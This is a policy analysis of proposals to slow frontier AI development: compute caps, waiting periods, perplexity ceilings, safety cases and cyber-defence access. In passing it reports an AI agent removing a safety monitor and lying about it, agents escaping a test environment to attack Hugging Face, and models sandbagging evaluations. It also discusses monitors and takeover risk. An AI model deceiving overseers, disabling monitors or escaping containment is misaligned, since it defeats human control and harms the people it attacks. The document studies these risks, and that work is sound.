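Both Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's trial limit how new models can be used to improve capabilities, so safety researchers could use a new model at once. There is a good case for this, because they need to test the newest model, and it may also be the best tool for finding faults in other models or monitoring them. If the company's safety staff had to use older models during the wait, they would gain time but lose the new model's help.

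But safety research and capability research overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model a more useful programmer. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find the two very difficult to tell apart, partly because companies know more about their own research than regulators do and partly because most research is a mixture of both. Ideally, the project would exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

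The paper's preferred solution is to exempt safety work only if the developer publishes it. Each developer would set aside a minimum share of its computing power for safety research and publish the results and nearly all of the code. It would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety work, because it would be paying for research that benefits its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the developer had published the work, not judge its purpose.

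A company that must publish its code will be reluctant to test safety methods on its production systems, where they matter most. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve redactions, such as code that reveals how a model is built. It would initially allow the research 5 per cent of computing power, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share to about 25 per cent if the arrangement worked. Alternatively, auditors could keep the research confidential and estimate how much its findings would improve the company's frontier models.

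An exemption that depends on a project's purpose suits a leader, which can keep its results to itself. A duty to publish helps followers, because they can use any useful methods the leader releases. If only the US slowed down, Chinese developers could read the same results. This is one reason the AI Futures Project limits publication to safety research in that case but wants all AI research published under an international agreement.

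### Capping the computing power for AI research

An AI R&D compute cap counts all the compute a developer uses to make its models more capable, whether for training runs, experiments, or AI models that work as researchers. To run more AI researchers, a developer at the cap has to train less or do fewer experiments. The cap does not count compute used to serve customers.

By contrast, a developer could comply with a cap on a single training run by doing many smaller runs or by spending the computing power in other ways. Epoch AI mentions distillation and the training of reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Both use a lot of computing power and improve capabilities, but neither is part of the main training run. Epoch AI also notes that some kinds of training improve a model much more than others for the same computing power, so a limit on the total does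 not determine how capable the model will be.

The AI Futures Project would impose its cap indirectly, by setting minimum shares for other uses. A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capabilities. If SemiAnalysis is right that pretraining and post-training together use about 62 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's computing power, the rule would reduce their capability work at least twelvefold. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether the limits should start now.

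Developers could try to get around the cap by having a customer do the work for them. An outside firm could use the developer's model to generate training data and sell the data back, while the developer recorded the computing power as customer service. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, and have auditors check that the customers are real. Two developers could also rent each other's models for research, so the cap would have to count the computing power a developer rents as well as what it owns.

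How much a cap slows progress depends on whether better methods need large experiments. In the theoretical model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), they do. If computing power grows half as fast in this model, the length of tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. But the model assumes that AI cannot keep improving itself through better software alone, the possibility that worries many supporters of a cap.

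Historical evidence is less encouraging for caps. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and found that developers could have made about half of them even under strict limits on computing power. This count weights every improvement equally, so the other half may have mattered more. Among the improvements that took significant resources, requirements doubled each year, so a fixed cap may become more restrictive over time. Barnett nevertheless concludes that caps alone probably would not be enough, and they would be even less likely to be enough if AI researchers learn to find improvements with fewer experiments.

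A cap and a waiting period would also take effect at different times. A cap slows research immediately, whether or not AI does much of it. A waiting period, which allows only older models in research, permits faster progress than a cap at first and slower progress later, when each new model would make a bigger difference. Lifland supports both kinds of limit and prefers caps to Amodei's proposal to block models that reach capability thresholds without adequate safety measures.

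### Who pays for a waiting period

A waiting period slows the leader and the follower by different proportions, whereas the earlier example assumed that a speed limit slows both by the same proportion. Suppose the leader's new model would make its research 50 per cent faster, while the follower's would make its research only 10 per cent faster. If both must wait 60 days, the leader loses 20 days of progress and the follower about five and a half.

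The follower might not lose even that much. If it can rent an older model from the leader that is as good as its own new one, it loses nothing. Amodei's rule applies to models at the frontier, so it may not cover the follower's model. In that case, the follower would catch up by 20 days with each new generation, minus whatever it loses by having less of the leader's work to copy. The closest competitors, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, would lose about equally if both had to wait.

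A voluntary waiting period slows only the company that adopts it. Fist and colleagues want policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers, but Anthropic's trial disadvantages Anthropic as long as no other company joins. The disadvantage is small at 14 days. If each new model made research 25 per cent faster, Anthropic would lose less than three days per model. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 18 days per model and have a much stronger reason to insist that its rivals wait too.

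With a longer wait, the leader could also release a new model before the wait was over, and rivals could then rent it for their AI research while the leader's own researchers could not use it for theirs. This problem would not arise during Anthropic's 14-day trial, because testing before release usually takes longer than that. But Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September and released a variant on 9 November, so a 60-to-90-day wait could have ended after the release. The rule would therefore have to apply to every frontier developer that uses a model, whoever trained it, and the leader would have to check what its customers were doing with the model.

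### Equal cuts and equal caps

Developers differ much more in computing power than in model quality. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Cutting every developer's computing power by the same percentage would therefore have very different effects from capping it at the same absolute level.

In this example, the leader has 160 units of computing power for AI research and the follower has 10, the same ratio the Institute for Progress estimates between the top American and Chinese companies. The last column uses the institute's figures, which make each doubling of computing power worth a little over three months, and ignores drafting.

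| Rule | Leader's research compute | Follower's research compute | Ratio | Lead from computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 160 | 10 | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Both cut by 50 per cent | 80 | 5 | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Cap of 40 units each | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months |
| Cap of 10 units each | 10 | 10 | 1 to 1 | None |

The leader would prefer the percentage cut, which preserves its advantage. A cap of 40 units would not require the follower to cut back and would leave it room to grow, so the follower would prefer the cap. If the follower reached 40 units, the leader would no longer have an advantage in computing power. Any change in the lead would take time to appear, because past research remains useful after a cut.

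Even though the percentage cut keeps the ratio between the two the same, it hurts the follower more. With 80 units, the leader can still train a large model and run many experiments. With five, the follower may be unable to train a competitive model. A rule that limits research to a percentage of total computing power would also let the leader undo the cut by buying more chips. If it doubled its chips, it could again use 160 units for research, while a follower without money or access to chips would stay at five.

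The AI Futures Project argues that a compute-based limit would apply to all frontier companies equally, making it hard for a government to punish a company it dislikes. That is an advantage over rules that depend on an official's judgement. But the project's version, which reserves 70 per cent of a company's computing power for outside customers, assumes that the company has enough customers to use it. A leader with a popular product could earn more from the chips it moved out of research, while a follower with too few customers would have to leave chips idle and keep paying for them.

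If only American companies accepted the cap, the size of the cut would matter more than its form. According to ChinaTalk, limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power, so even a large cut loses less ground than its size suggests. This is plausible for a cut of one half, which would lose little more than three months on the institute's figures. The twelvefold cut implied by the 5 per cent limit would lose almost twelve months, or about nine if, as the AI Futures Project assumes, published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would. Chinese developers would have less to copy, which would preserve some of the lead, but the United States could probably not sustain such a severe cut for long unless China accepted one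 too.

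## Setting a common capability ceiling

To set a capability ceiling, developers choose a way to measure models, a level on that measure and a safety condition that must hold before anyone goes above it. Below that level, each developer can use all the chips and AI help it has. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, whose author works at Anthropic, gives the basic reason for holding capabilities back, which is that safety work takes time at every stage of development. A pause of fixed length can end before that work is done, but a ceiling stays in place until the safety condition is met.

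### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter proposing a simple ceiling. Its signatories, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not stop soon.

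"Pause Giant AI Experiments" set GPT-4 as the capability ceiling but gave no test for deciding whether an unfinished model would exceed it. The pause could also end after six months even if the safety protocols developed during it were poor.

The ceiling proposed in the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" would have restricted only developers that could train a model stronger than GPT-4 within six months, which meant OpenAI and perhaps Google. Google first claimed to have passed GPT-4 in December 2023, and Anthropic in March 2024. Musk, who signed the letter, founded xAI the same month. Its first model, released that November, was still weaker than GPT-4, so the pause he called for would not have delayed the company.

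### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a ceiling with a safety condition. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring out what a model can already do. He thinks a single number, perplexity, tracks progress in pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

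He fears that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining itself. For more than a year OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems in mathematics, and then one model suddenly began to solve them. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would not keep up. His plan has four parts:

1. Developers agree on how to evaluate very capable models and how to attack the arguments for their safety, in time for the first use of those models.
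2. They agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit themselves not to cross it.
3. They state concretely what they must achieve before they go further. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.
4. They set later limits in the same way.

Pachocki chose monitoring because he expects current methods of auditing models to become less reliable and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed a case of the kind he worries about, in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it.

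In *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, Rosario (2026) notes that the chief scientist did not name the first limit or a starting date. Altman endorsed the plan at once, but The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ and wanted the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor models.

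Altman and Brockman gave another reason for a ceiling, which Pachocki had not given. They think people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers have aligned it perfectly. Better safety techniques could raise the limit on what people can control, and so could growth in people's own abilities.

### What log-perplexity measures

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, depends only on the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

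*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of tokens and *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ to the second, and so on. Perplexity itself is *e* raised to the power *L*.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.4. These multiply to 0.04, whose natural logarithm is −3.22, so the log-perplexity is 3.22/4, or about 0.80. The perplexity is 2.24, which means the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among 2.24 equally likely tokens. If a better model gives the third token 0.5 instead of 0.25, log-perplexity falls to 0.63. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

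OpenAI published some scores in text and others in a graph. The table also includes a figure that thezvi quotes from Microsoft, which used OpenAI's test data with its permission. The last column gives the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming both companies use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
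|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with the recent leap in cyber and mathematical ability. He extrapolated the range of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress, and Exame (2026) notes that he did not propose it as the ceiling. He does not know what abilities will appear in that range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores (quoted by thezvi). Any number the parties choose will therefore be partly a guess about where danger begins.

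The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but it may matter more. No model can reach 0, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. Improving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of a model's avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.30. OpenAI expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in intelligence, so a second ceiling might have to be very close to the first.

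Perplexity has advantages as a limit. Developers track it during training and can forecast it from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they can stop before exceeding the limit. It also stays informative when benchmarks have become too easy. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, said in a post quoted by thezvi that perplexity is a better basis for pacing than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. A fixed compute limit would not restrict those gains.

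### Different tokens, different data

Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) objected on the day of the proposal that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Smaller tokens are individually easier to predict, so an Anthropic model would look closer to any fixed limit than an equally good OpenAI model. The effect can be large, as in this invented example, where two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well.

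| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Total loss over the text | 200 | 200 |
| Log-perplexity (loss per token) | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Bits per byte | 0.29 | 0.29 |

With a ceiling of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone, removes this difference, as the last row shows. The last row also divides by ln 2 to convert the loss to bits. Microsoft's Suleyman has suggested bits per byte for this reason, though dividing by the number of characters would work too.

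Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to Davidmanheim that nobody had made a specific proposal yet and that the adjustment is not hard. He answered that companies acting in good faith should not leave it to their rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. The employees are right that the adjustment is not hard, but without it, OpenAI's rule would have tended to stop the company's closest competitor first, and a proposal for a common limit should probably have mentioned that.

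Bits per byte does not correct for differences in the test data. OpenAI tested its models on internal code it had kept out of their training. Other developers cannot repeat the test unless OpenAI gives them the code, as it did for Microsoft. A model trained on code written in the same style also has an advantage. thezvi adds that the sample is small, and reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts this. A neutral body would need its own collection of texts in several languages and subjects, kept secret so that nobody could train on it.

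*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity sometimes favours the less accurate of two models, even on shared data. For example, two models might answer ten questions that each have two possible answers. The first gets nine right but gives each of its answers a probability of 60 per cent. The second gets eight right with 90 per cent confidence, and gives the correct answer 30 per cent on the two it gets wrong. The second model has the better log-perplexity (0.33 against 0.55, where lower is better), although the first is right more often. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports the same objection from Google DeepMind researchers. The problem matters when two models are close to the ceiling, but less for the long decline in perplexity from GPT-3.5 to today's models.

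### Ability that the score misses

A bigger gap in Pachocki's measure, as he acknowledges, is that reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A ceiling set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed the much more capable GPT-5.2, which scored little better than GPT-4 on this measure. The same ceiling would probably have blocked GPT-4.5, an older but larger model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

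thezvi accepts that models with better scores solved the mathematics problems but questions whether the better scores were the cause, since everything about the models was improving at once. The score would still be useful if it merely moved with ability. It becomes dangerous when developers work to improve ability in ways the score does not register, and a ceiling would give them a strong reason to do exactly that.

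Developers could also manipulate the score directly. They normally want a low perplexity, but under a ceiling they want one that looks high. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is easy to make the score worse while hardly harming the abilities people care about. For example, a developer could take a tenth of the probability away from every prediction and spread it evenly over all possible tokens. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor who can examine the model would catch this. Leaving certain kinds of text out of the training data would be harder to catch, because it would look like an ordinary design decision.

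Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures are easier to game, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough. A ceiling could also include tests of what the finished model can do, and take effect when any measure reaches its limit. A developer might then train its model to do badly on those tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks to reveal any hidden ability, and by having AI models search the developer's research records for signs of such training.

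Rivals could not run any of these checks from outside. They would need a trusted evaluator with access to every developer's unreleased models, including the base model before post-training, and some assurance that no other model exists. So far OpenAI and Microsoft have published comparable scores. Anthropic has said publicly that it prefers capability tests, but according to thezvi it has not named one. He thinks securities law may prevent the company from publishing its perplexity figures before 14 December, when the quiet period after its share offering ends.

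### Amodei's capability thresholds

Amodei also wants to tie progress to safety. The main idea of his fifth principle for US law, "pacing the frontier of AI", is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match (quoted in Lifland). A government would do the blocking, so no developer could opt out when it became inconvenient, whereas Pachocki's limits would rest on an industry standard.

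The two plans also differ in whose progress on safety counts. Pachocki would keep everyone below the line until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a milestone, which suggests progress by the field as a whole. If one company invented a good monitor and published it, everyone could go past the line. Under Amodei's principle, each developer would have to show that its own precautions match its own model. A leader with a large safety team could pass the threshold while a follower with a similar model had to wait, and the gap between them would grow.

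A follower would therefore prefer a milestone that lets the whole field pass the ceiling, while a leader that is good at safety would prefer to pass on its own merits. But even with a common milestone, somebody would still have to check each developer before it passed, because a company can have access to a good monitor and install it badly. Altman and Brockman ask developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each threshold but do not say whether one demonstration would be enough for every developer.

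Amodei's principle depends on government officials or auditors who can tell whether a company's precautions are good or only well documented. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes mandatory risk reports but cannot see how to specify them in a way that would stop a reluctant company from gaming them. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI safety law and keeps another as its actual policy.

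### The dispute over safety cases

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a popular plan based on safety cases. Before a company deploys a model, it must convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If it fails to convince them, it must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns. Amodei's thresholds are similar to this plan, and Lifland cites Westover's essay to argue against them.

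Westover objects that deployment is not the only danger. Somebody could steal a company's new methods and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model. Blocking deployments may also come too late. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is.

He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, the cases would be complicated, and companies would press hard to continue. He expects the companies to continue dangerously with the auditors' approval.

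A common ceiling avoids part of this criticism because it applies to training as well as deployment, and the parties can set it well short of the level they consider dangerous. If they expect danger at 0.70, they can stop at 0.74 to allow for a run that turns out better than forecast. It is also easier to determine whether a model has crossed a number than whether it is safe. But the theft problem remains, because researchers below the ceiling keep finding better methods. Somebody must also eventually decide whether the safety condition holds, and Westover's criticism applies in full to that decision. Even a seemingly concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, may not settle the question, because a new monitor that catches 95 per cent of planted misbehaviour might miss the kind that matters.

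The best reply comes from Westover's own organisation, the AI Futures Project, which argued in August that a good system of risk assessments would be better than a constant limit on research compute, because a constant limit adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Assessors could slow developers down late, when each month is worth more because the risks are higher and better AI can help with safety research. They could also reward precautions that don't count under a compute limit. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own aims on to its successor would have to withdraw it, and a company that chose a safer but less efficient design could earn permission to continue.

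The group's example shows that such a system might be far from safe. The group supposes that AI would go from fully automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in a year and a half, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Risk assessments might cut this to about 40 per cent without letting China overtake the United States. That is equivalent to a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. The figures are illustrative, and the group thinks even that monthly limit might be extremely difficult to meet.

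In an older reply, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warned that mature risk management for AI could take decades. He wanted companies to adopt rough commitments early, notice what goes wrong and keep revising them, much as they do with products. Critics would then judge a company by how often it revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it left open, not only by the rigour of its first version. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that people can survive and learn from, but much less so for the irreversible failure that Westover fears, because nobody could revise the rules afterwards.

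The AI Futures Project's August and November positions are compatible, because the group had already warned in August that a capability ceiling would need more preparation and that a poor version could crowd out simpler limits. For now the group prefers compute caps. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. A ceiling could work alongside such a cap, mainly as a safeguard in case better methods made the cap ineffective.

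### Crowding at the line

The leader reaches a common ceiling first and stops, which lets followers catch up. OpenAI has had a model at about 0.76, whereas Microsoft's MAI-2 Base was at 0.819 (lower numbers mean greater capability). With a ceiling at 0.70, Microsoft would have about twice as far to go, and OpenAI's newest models may be even closer. Followers that depend on drafting take longer, but they eventually reach the ceiling too, and any that had not signed the agreement would have no reason to stop there.

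Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume from a worse position. The leader would make that blunder by waiting a long time at a common ceiling, unless it valued the added safety more than its lead. If the ceiling covered only perplexity, the leader could keep some advantage through reinforcement learning, and developers would compete there instead.

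When the ceiling lifts, several developers resume from almost the same capability level. Suppose each has an independent 2 per cent chance of making a disastrous mistake in the next stage. The chance of at least one such mistake is 2 per cent if only the leader enters that stage, but almost 10 per cent if five developers enter it together. Without a ceiling, the other four would have reached the stage later and could have learned from what happened to the leader.

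Developers would also come out of the wait with new methods and chips. Stein-Perlman points out that a limit on models lets this knowledge accumulate, so progress could be much faster after the ceiling is lifted than before it was set. Developers with equal capabilities have no lead that would give them time for caution, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model they keep cooperating only if each would quickly notice another breaking away.

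The next step is therefore likely to be more hurried if the parties simply remove the ceiling, even if they have met the safety condition. It could be safer if they have already agreed on a second ceiling close to the first and kept evaluators inside every company, because a developer that rushed ahead would soon have to stop again. Pachocki wants successive limits but has not proposed that developers agree on the second before lifting the first. They would agree on the second much more easily while they are all still waiting at the first.

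## What the parties mean by security

A developer, a bank, a parents' group and a defence ministry could all agree that AI should slow down until it is secure, but mean different things by "secure". The word can refer to at least four conditions. These conditions support different limits, so a developer can meet one condition and fail another with the same model.

| Meaning of security | Main danger | Limit it supports | What it leaves free |
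|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Criminals or hostile states use AI to attack software and networks | Restricted access, with defenders first | Training, and release of a version with weaker cyber abilities |
| Weight security | Somebody steals the model | No training of a dangerous model until its developer can protect the weights | Access through the developer's own servers |
| Consumer safety | Products harm the people who use them | Conditions on release and on product features | Training and internal research |
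| Control | A model acts outside what its developer has authorised | Limits on training and internal deployment as well as release | Sale of older, well-tested models |

### Deriving the limits

Cyber defence depends on who uses a model. In June, Amodei wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had revealed risks to the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software is useful to both the bank and a thief, so the natural limit is on access, and the bank should get the model first.

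Weight security concerns who holds a copy of a model's weights. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model, so a thief could take a model before anyone releases it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that has published its weights can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The same would be true of a stolen copy. A developer that cannot protect a dangerous model should therefore not train it yet, which was Anthropic's main argument for its delay in the autumn.

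Consumer safety covers fraud, privacy, harm to minors and unreliable products. Nick Reese, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, suggested in the Los Angeles Times that people judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether flights are on time and don't crash. Passengers have little reason to care how fast engineers are designing the next aircraft. Similarly, a party worried about consumers wants conditions on products and may not mind what a company trains in private.

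Slowing frontier AI development would not do much for a party concerned with consumer safety. Maya Mikhailov, head of Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the newest models. If an older chatbot gives children bad advice, delaying its successor leaves the older one on sale. Protecting consumers therefore also requires rules for existing products.

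Control is about what a model does without a malicious user. In his November essay, Amodei separates this from misuse. He thinks misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how well it tests them, whereas loss of control depends on careful training, the ability to see what is happening inside a model, and whether the developer will hold the model back when something looks wrong. Release rules come too late for this danger because a model can do harm before it is released. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has since deactivated, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face.

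Limits meant to maintain control can be very short. OpenAI requires staff to pause an activity if its monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This stops one job, perhaps for an hour. Pausing all reinforcement learning serves the same purpose on a much larger scale.

Some security specialists would rather restrict what AI agents can reach than slow the improvement of their abilities. Diana Kelley of Noma Security says in SC Media's *Trump pushes back on Anthropic CEO's call for an AI slowdown* that agents taking over the whole internet, as Amodei fears, would be a huge leap from what they do now. She finds large networks of hijacked machines a credible threat, and recommends minimal permissions, separate networks and tightly restricted internet access. OpenAI has adopted several of these measures.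 They are worth having at any speed of development, but each must withstand a model that is good at finding flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Better containment may therefore take time to develop.

### The case for a defenders' head start

People who worry about cyberattacks often oppose a broad slowdown. Their case has four premises:

1. Attackers will soon have models as capable as today's strongest ones.
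2. Defenders who get a strong model earlier can use the time to find and fix flaws.
3. Withholding the model from everybody delays defenders more than it delays attackers.
4. Attackers' models will keep improving, so defenders will need better ones too.

If the first three are true, the leader should give its model to selected defenders immediately. The fourth is the reason to continue training.

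An extension of the earlier examples shows how much access matters. In month 0, a leader finishes a model that is much better at finding flaws. A follower is six months behind, and when it matches the leader's model, it publishes its own model's weights, so attackers get them too. The leader continues its research at normal speed. If the leader withholds this model for six months, it also withholds each later one for six months. The dates for a drafting follower come from the same version of Gan's formula as in the release-pause example.

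| What the leader does | Defenders get the model | Attackers get an equal, if the follower works alone | Attackers get an equal, if the follower drafts | Defenders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases it to everyone | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 months |
| Withholds it from everyone | Month 6 | Month 6 | Month 9.4 | 0 to 3.4 months |
| Gives it only to vetted defenders | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 9.4 | 6 to 9.4 months |

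Withholding the model from everyone slows a drafting follower by more than three months, but defenders lose six months. Vetted access keeps the follower's delay without this loss to defenders. It also does better than general release, where attackers who got past the public model's safeguards could use it in month 0, eliminating the defenders' head start. This advantage depends on good vetting, because if one partner's account leaks, attackers may have the model as early as the defenders do.

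The case for continuing to train is weaker than the case for vetted access. If only the leader stopped training, defenders would still have the finished model and stay ahead for six months. After that the follower would overtake the leader, and attackers could have better tools than defenders. Someone who cares only about cyber defence could therefore accept a pause by the leader alone for a few months, but not for years. If both slowed to half speed, defenders would have twice as long before a follower working alone matched the model. The fourth premise is therefore a reason for the leader not to slow down alone, but hardly a reason to oppose a joint slowdown.

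Someone who wants to protect consumers would stop general release until the products are safe, but would have no particular objection to training. This conflicts with cyber defence only if the ban has no exception for vetted defenders. Such an exception is easy to write, because a hospital's security team is not an ordinary consumer. The conflict between cyber defence and control is harder to settle. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want to stop training altogether, and an exception on access could not then give defenders the better model they will need later, because it would not exist.

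### How soon attackers catch up

AISI tested two of the best open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and reported in July 2026 that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

One part of the test had 70 tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In the other part, models attempted a full attack on a simulated company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. V4-Pro's lag on this network was therefore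 more than seven months, so AISI's overall range slightly understates it.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker may accept a model that gets less far if trying it on many targets costs so little.

The study supports the first premise for the abilities that closed models had in early 2026. It is less informative about Mythos Preview, which made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen, because AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July and found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. The Decoder adds that Kimi K3 still beat GLM-5.2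 and did not refuse offensive work. Barry found a lag of six to seven months for the later GLM-5.3, which is at the upper end of AISI's range.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, after many of its partners had used it for several weeks. Counting from the announcement, a lag of four to seven months would have given defenders until some time between early August and early November before attackers had an equally capable model. Anthropic expected a longer lag. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or eight to fourteen months after the April announcement.

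Those months matter more as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Astra after the same lag of four to seven months, attackers will have this ability between January and April 2027.

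AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, its software lacked the latest fixes, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but not proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The models did their own security research and devised new techniques to solve the problems they met, so an earlier assessment by Derek Banks, a security researcher quoted by SC Media, now looks too reassuring. He had said in September that AI agents only did what human attackers already do, faster and on a larger scale.

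### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which the company first offered Mythos Preview. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, had access by early April, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

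By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Confirming flaws, reporting them and distributing repairs had become slower than finding them. A head start protects a system only once its owner has installed the repairs. If defenders found 10,000 flaws at once and repaired 1,500 a month, a rate invented for illustration, 4,000 would remain open after four months and 1,000 after six. The longer end of AISI's range therefore gives much more protection than the shorter end.

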